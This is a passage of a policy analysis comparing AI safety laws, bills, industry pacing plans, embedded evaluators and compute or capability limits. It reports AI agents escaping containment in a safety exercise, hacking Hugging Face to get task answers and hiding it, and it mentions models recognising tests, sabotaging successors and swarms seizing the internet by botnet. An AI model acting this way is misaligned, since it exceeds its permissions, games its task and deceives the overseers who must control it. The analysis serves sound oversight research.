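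Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. They must also document how much compute they used. The Commission's AI Office can demand those records. It can also test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

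The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. According to the news site Forkast, the Commission has since used Article 91 of the Act to request information from more than 30 AI companies.

These powers make a false report much riskier than it was under the American order, but they mostly concern which models a company may offer in Europe. The Commission would have little say if an American or Chinese developer trained an enormous model at home and never offered it in Europe.

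### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model.

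Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. A rule covering only products would not require these summaries, which matter because a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

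As passed, SB 53 did not require developers to undergo an outside audit or get permission to train. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with the full duties. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Employees are probably the most likely people to expose a false statement, as in the whistleblower layer that Baker and colleagues describe.

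In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He has since moved towards outside checks, signing an order in September 2026 to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026).

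### The Gladstone plan

The US government had already paid for a report that recommended a legal cap. In November 2022 the State Department gave Gladstone AI, a small consulting firm, a $250,000 contract to study the security risks of advanced AI. The firm's action plan came out in early 2024, and Billy Perrigo described it in TIME that March.

Gladstone proposed that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above the amount used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Developers would need permission for training runs above a second, lower threshold. The agency could raise the limit once developers had shown that the best models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous. Gladstone also called for tighter controls on making and exporting chips, and suggested that the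 government urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights.

The cap was meant to slow the race between developers, but it would have applied only to those under American law. A rival government would have had to rely on American assurances that the agency was enforcing it.

The report's first page states that its contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the cap. The government never did, so the plan is evidence of little more than officials' willingness to hear the case for a limit.

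### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. They released its text the same day, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the date of introduction as 3 September. But on that day a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public.

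The announcement cited a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done.

Sanders and Casar's bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

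The first definition sets a low bar. Today's best models already match people on a broad range of tasks, and most people who talk about superintelligence mean something far beyond that. Stan's account of the bill text gives a stricter definition, a system that beats people in most domains, which is closer to the one in MIRI's treaty. A court would need to know which definition is right, since the first might cover models already on sale.

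The pause would instead use a numerical threshold, immediately stopping work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the level at which the European Union's extra duties begin. It would make another training run like Llama 3's illegal but allow one like DeepSeek-V3's, which MIRI's treaty would ban.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, so a president or Congress that opposed the department could prolong the pause by failing to fund or staff it. Once the pause ended, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter.

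### How the department would check compliance

Most of the checks in the Sanders and Casar bill resemble licensing. Companies would submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles for dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down. It would supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department.

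All this works best on a company that has told the department what it is doing. The sponsors' summary mentions no chip register, data centre inspections or duty on cloud companies to report large customers, which other proposals use to find hidden training runs. The department might create some of these tools through its own rules. Even then, it would find it hard to confirm that a forbidden model had been destroyed, because the owner could have kept a copy.

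The pause would begin before the department existed and end once it was working, so somebody else would have to enforce it. A developer with 10,000 H100s could reach the threshold in about a month. Federal prosecutors could punish the developer afterwards, but they have no obvious way to detect the training run in time to stop it.

The bill relies heavily on fear of punishment. A person who broke or evaded its rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forcing a company to dissolve. These penalties should deter a large American company, whose executives have a lot to lose and whose thousands of employees could report them, but they would not deter a foreign government.

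The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The sponsors' summary does not specify what inspections the United States should offer or request. As it stands, Chinese officials would have no right to check whether American companies were obeying the American rules.

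### The dispute over "precursor" traits

The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including a system's ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

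In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Schlangen argues that the ban would outlaw products already in use. Schlangen points out that in their own press release, the sponsors credit today's models with two of the listed traits, hacking into computers and automating research to build smarter AI. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

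This objection is hard to answer on the wording Schlangen quotes. "Possess" seems to cover anyone who keeps a downloaded model with one of the traits, and many current models can deceive people in some circumstances. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology. If he means to exempt ordinary models, the list needs a threshold for the strength of each trait, and the department would need tests to measure that strength.

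The pause's compute threshold is fairly clear, but it misses a dangerous model trained with less compute. The list of traits could catch that model, but a developer may not discover a banned trait until after training, when it would already possess an illegal system.

### Who supports the ban

ABC News reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Another supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said, speaking only for himself, that the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their systems more advanced.

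Some people who share these fears think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between the United States and China.

Casar acknowledged another objection. People in the tech industry and elsewhere had told him they oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement, because foreign competitors could carry on. He replied that no other industry gets to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for regulation, but it doesn't address foreign competition. A stronger reply would be that a domestic pause gains time and makes an American offer to stop more credible, though it also gives up something Washington could have traded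 for a Chinese pause.

The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and describes AI as a race that the United States must win. Forkast called the bill a "legislative marker" and noted that it had no cosponsors.

In March 2026, Sanders had introduced a simpler limit in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Inspectors could check such a moratorium, in person or with satellite images, far more easily than a ban on superintelligence, since a building site is hard to hide. But developers could keep training AI in existing data centres.

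### The FRONTIER Act

A more conventional bill would leave training legal and make developers submit to outside checks. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill with a text dated 22 July, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer's duties then depend on its finances over the previous 36 months:

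| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new frontier model; tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo assessment by a licensed verifier |

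The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers after reviewing their methods and independence from the industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved fell short, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice.

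Verifiers would judge precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A verifier who expected enormous benefits could therefore approve a model with a substantial chance of disaster.

One power in the bill could stop a training run. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development or deployment if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. The power applies only to particular models, and the department would first need evidence of the danger, much of which would come from the developer.

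The compute threshold is also likely to become less useful, because the Under Secretary may raise it but not lower it. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and its developer would have no duties for it under the bill. A company could spend $10 billion on AI and still avoid the Act if it kept every model below the threshold. The one-way rule protects small companies from growing regulation, but a law about dangerous abilities should let the threshold fall as those abilities take less compute.

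An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, handled this better. It would set up a federal programme to test advanced systems. The bill starts from the same threshold of 10^26 operations but would let the responsible secretary propose a new definition.

### Federal rules against state laws

Much of the fight over the FRONTIER Act has been about whether it would replace state laws. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the override could have covered three state laws on frontier developers, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

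The later bill is narrower. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, it would leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states, but would still override state laws that impose new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Much of SB 53 deals with these last three subjects.

In a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules. Another supporter said the bill would spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. The federal bill would be stricter than SB 53 for the largest developers because of its licensed verifiers and emergency power. But states could no longer respond on their own if the federal threshold became outdated.

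LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, with at most six sponsors, drawn from both parties, and referrals to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. In September 2026 the bill was still pending in the energy and commerce committee. The White House has preferred voluntary measures. Roll Call reported that, days before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

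### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, so the government would have less control over who judged the models. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar test but lets the Secretary of Commerce issue the order. Requiring a court's agreement protects companies from a hasty or politically motivated order. It also delays action, and judges would have to weigh technical evidence that comes largely from the company opposing the order.

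The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also set out principles for legislation.

### The next Congress

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November 2026, Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said that a "skinny bill" on this alone might attract some Republicans.

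Casar referred an interviewer to his existing bill with Sanders for the details of such a ban. But Schlangen notes that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. A narrower bill would need a definition that separates forbidden self-improvement from the help with programming and experiments that AI companies already get from their models every day. Inspectors would then have to see how a company does its research, and they could not learn this by counting chips or operations.

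## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: Anthropic's pacing plan and the White House accord

Outsiders can learn how an AI company does its research only if the company lets them in or a law requires it to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered to let them in without waiting for a law. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he argued that AI companies should slow down, with independent evaluators working inside them to confirm that they had.

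Amodei still thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense when it appeared, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed when OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved just as badly but was more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

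Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three parts, which need not happen in strict order. Every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The United States and other democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments. These agreements could start with something in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop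 biological weapons (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Fortune).

### Why the plan starts with evaluators

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for the "verifiability" of any promise to slow down, because a company's own reports cannot show whether it kept its promise. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

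Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound regardless.

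For enforcing a limit on training, the main advantage of an evaluator inside the company is that they could see a large run while it was still going on. They could compare the declared compute with the cluster's job records and question engineers about any mismatch.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic promised evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control, according to Nolan. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), by mid-October the company had provided equipment, workspace and access to internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, but Anthropic could still require some redactions.

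In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic counts information about compute as commercially sensitive, but a verifier would need it to check a training cap. An embedded evaluator could read the compute figure in private and publish only a conclusion, such as "below the cap".

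On 5 November, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which made it clearer how much the public learns this way. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

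Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but METR did tell them something Anthropic had not. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

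This kind of evidence would be much less convincing abroad. A Chinese official would have little reason to accept an American nonprofit's conclusions when an American company had removed most of the supporting evidence.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. This is a fair description of their daily work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and speak directly to employees.

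The comparison fails on authority, because a bank supervisor's powers come from the law and the bank cannot dismiss the supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants.

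Gyges suspects that the arrangement is an attempt to evade oversight. METR's November findings count against that, because METR used them to publicly question Anthropic's own risk report. But the point about authority still holds, because Anthropic could end the access after an embarrassing report, and only a law could prevent that. Amodei has asked governments to make other leading companies accept embedded evaluators.

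Funding is another weak point. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

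Even a fully independent evaluator would need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. AI companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough to test, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her objection is strong against a promise that a model is safe, but much weaker against a promise to stay below a compute cap or delay a training run, because an evaluator could check that against records.

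### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord also covers today's leading AI models, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

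The accord is one page of text and one of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
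- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes problems

None of these provisions limits training, so a company could follow them all while training the largest model in history. An auditor who discovered a problem during a training run would report it to the company's board, and the accord gives no regulator the power to stop the run.

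The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Axios).

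OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's essay by pledging to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, and presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator sees only what its own evaluation needs.

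Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction weakens one of the main reasons for working inside a company, which is to learn from staff what management would not volunteer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, but its task does not include limiting the size of such runs.

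### The November proposals

Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
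- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- The law would pace the frontier more broadly, using limits tied to what models can do.

The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued. This is a firmer commitment to state authority than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated, which would have overridden some state laws.

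The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Only someone who could see the researchers' daily work would notice a breach, as with Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement.

### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

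The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median figures:

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pre-training | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
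| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By this estimate, each week of delay in pre-training postpones danger by less than a day, probably because research continues during the delay and the run can then use the better methods staff have found. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. His figures for the longer wait are the middle of a very wide range, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous.

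Embedded evaluators could probably verify the delay in pre-training, since a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The 14-day wait would be harder to verify, because researchers use models for many kinds of work and an evaluator would have to decide which of that work counted as capabilities research.

### Amodei's conditions for a halt

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely. On 7 December, Fox Business reported that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).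 He warned against the United States delaying on its own.

The December condition fits the word "infeasible", since nobody can yet verify a freeze between the United States and China. It is harder to reconcile with "undesirable", because a global freeze would also delay the benefits he describes. The most consistent reading is that he opposes any pause available now and would accept one he does not expect to be possible soon.

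A slowdown without China depends on how far ahead the United States is. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two without losing the American lead, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the lead was only about six months. A slowdown would use up the lead more slowly than a full stop would. Amodei also wants to slow China with tighter export controls, and Mowshowitz notes that he supports the Chip Security Act and two related bills.

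Lifland wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard for an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two of extra work is enough, a domestic slowdown might suffice. Lifland expects it to take many years, much longer than the American lead would last, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He is also more optimistic than Amodei about capping the compute companies use for AI research.

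Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of setting an example by leading the AI race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that spreading them justifies the acceleration. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic just before the first essay, had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

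Others question Amodei's right to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit agreed between today's leading companies could protect their position, which is a good reason to let a public body set it. Amodei's November proposals would partly do this.

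The White House rejects any slowdown. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. The White House's position is a serious obstacle for Amodei, because the coordination he wants between American companies would need the government's support.

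## Limits set by capability instead of compute

Companies or governments that agreed to slow AI development would need a shared measure of their progress. Most proposals use training compute, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer gave strong reasons to doubt that choice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that recent gains in capability have come mainly from better methods, known as algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

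Several American laws and bills set their main threshold at 10^26, so they would not cover those models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most.

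Outsiders usually overestimated the compute used to train Claude. The database charted by Our World in Data has no compute figure for about half of all notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

### How fast a fixed cap weakens

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. So t years after a cap of C FLOP takes effect, a run at the cap achieves what originally took

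C × 6^t

MIRI's draft treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. After two years, a run at that cap would be equivalent to a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which is almost as much as Llama 3 took. So although the treaty would forbid another run of Llama 3's size, a developer could legally train a model about as good two years later.

Governments could hold the permitted capability steady by dividing the cap by six every year:

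| Years since the cap began | What a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth in the original methods | Cap that keeps capability steady | Time for 16 H100s to reach the lowered cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |

The lowered cap would soon affect ordinary people. To preserve the two-year margin behind MIRI's 16-chip allowance, governments would have to cut the allowance to less than half a chip after two years and less than a tenth of a chip after three. A good gaming computer exceeds a tenth of a chip, so its owner would have to register it or give it up. Small developers would be affected sooner, because the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier, which the treaty allows with permission, would be illegal within two years.

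The same ability takes less compute each year, so in principle a falling cap does not make anyone's models worse, but only developers with the newest methods and data get the full efficiency gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public datasets and published designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data matter as much at the frontier, a university without the leading companies' private datasets would face a cap set for an efficiency it cannot reach.

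A rate of sixfold a year may also be too high for small runs. The two gains that Patel and Han found multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. One possible reason, which Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, is that many improvements do little in small runs and help more as runs grow. Scher and colleagues assumed that the compute needed would fall threefold a year, and proposed their ban on research to slow the fall. If negotiators assumed a threefold rate and the true rate was sixfold, the cap would be four times too loose after two years.

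### Computing that a training cap leaves out

Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to check, because much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which from outside can look like serving customers. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish had clarified that Anthropic's figures include this stage. A cap would need every developer to count it the same way.

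Models also do more of their computing at the time of use, which a cap on training compute doesn't count. A reasoning model writes out long chains of working before it answers. An answer that takes 500,000 tokens uses roughly a thousand times as much compute as a 500-token answer from the same model. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

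Research done by AI could make a fixed cap weaken faster. If methods everywhere improved twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, a cap would weaken 36-fold in one year instead of two. METR found a similar speed-up at Anthropic. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this finding rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute will hold back AI-run research, though the shortage could still slow it later.

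### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing developers by how well their models predict unseen text before any reinforcement learning. The usual score is the pretraining loss:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Perplexity expresses the same result on another scale. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives scores of 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary, GPT-4o typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, and Astra 47%.

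Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not pass it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, when they would set the next limit. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

Models may soon reach that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, used OpenAI's figures for models released since 2022 and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. In November OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the newer rate, the loss would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later. Governments would need to review a limit far more often than once a year.

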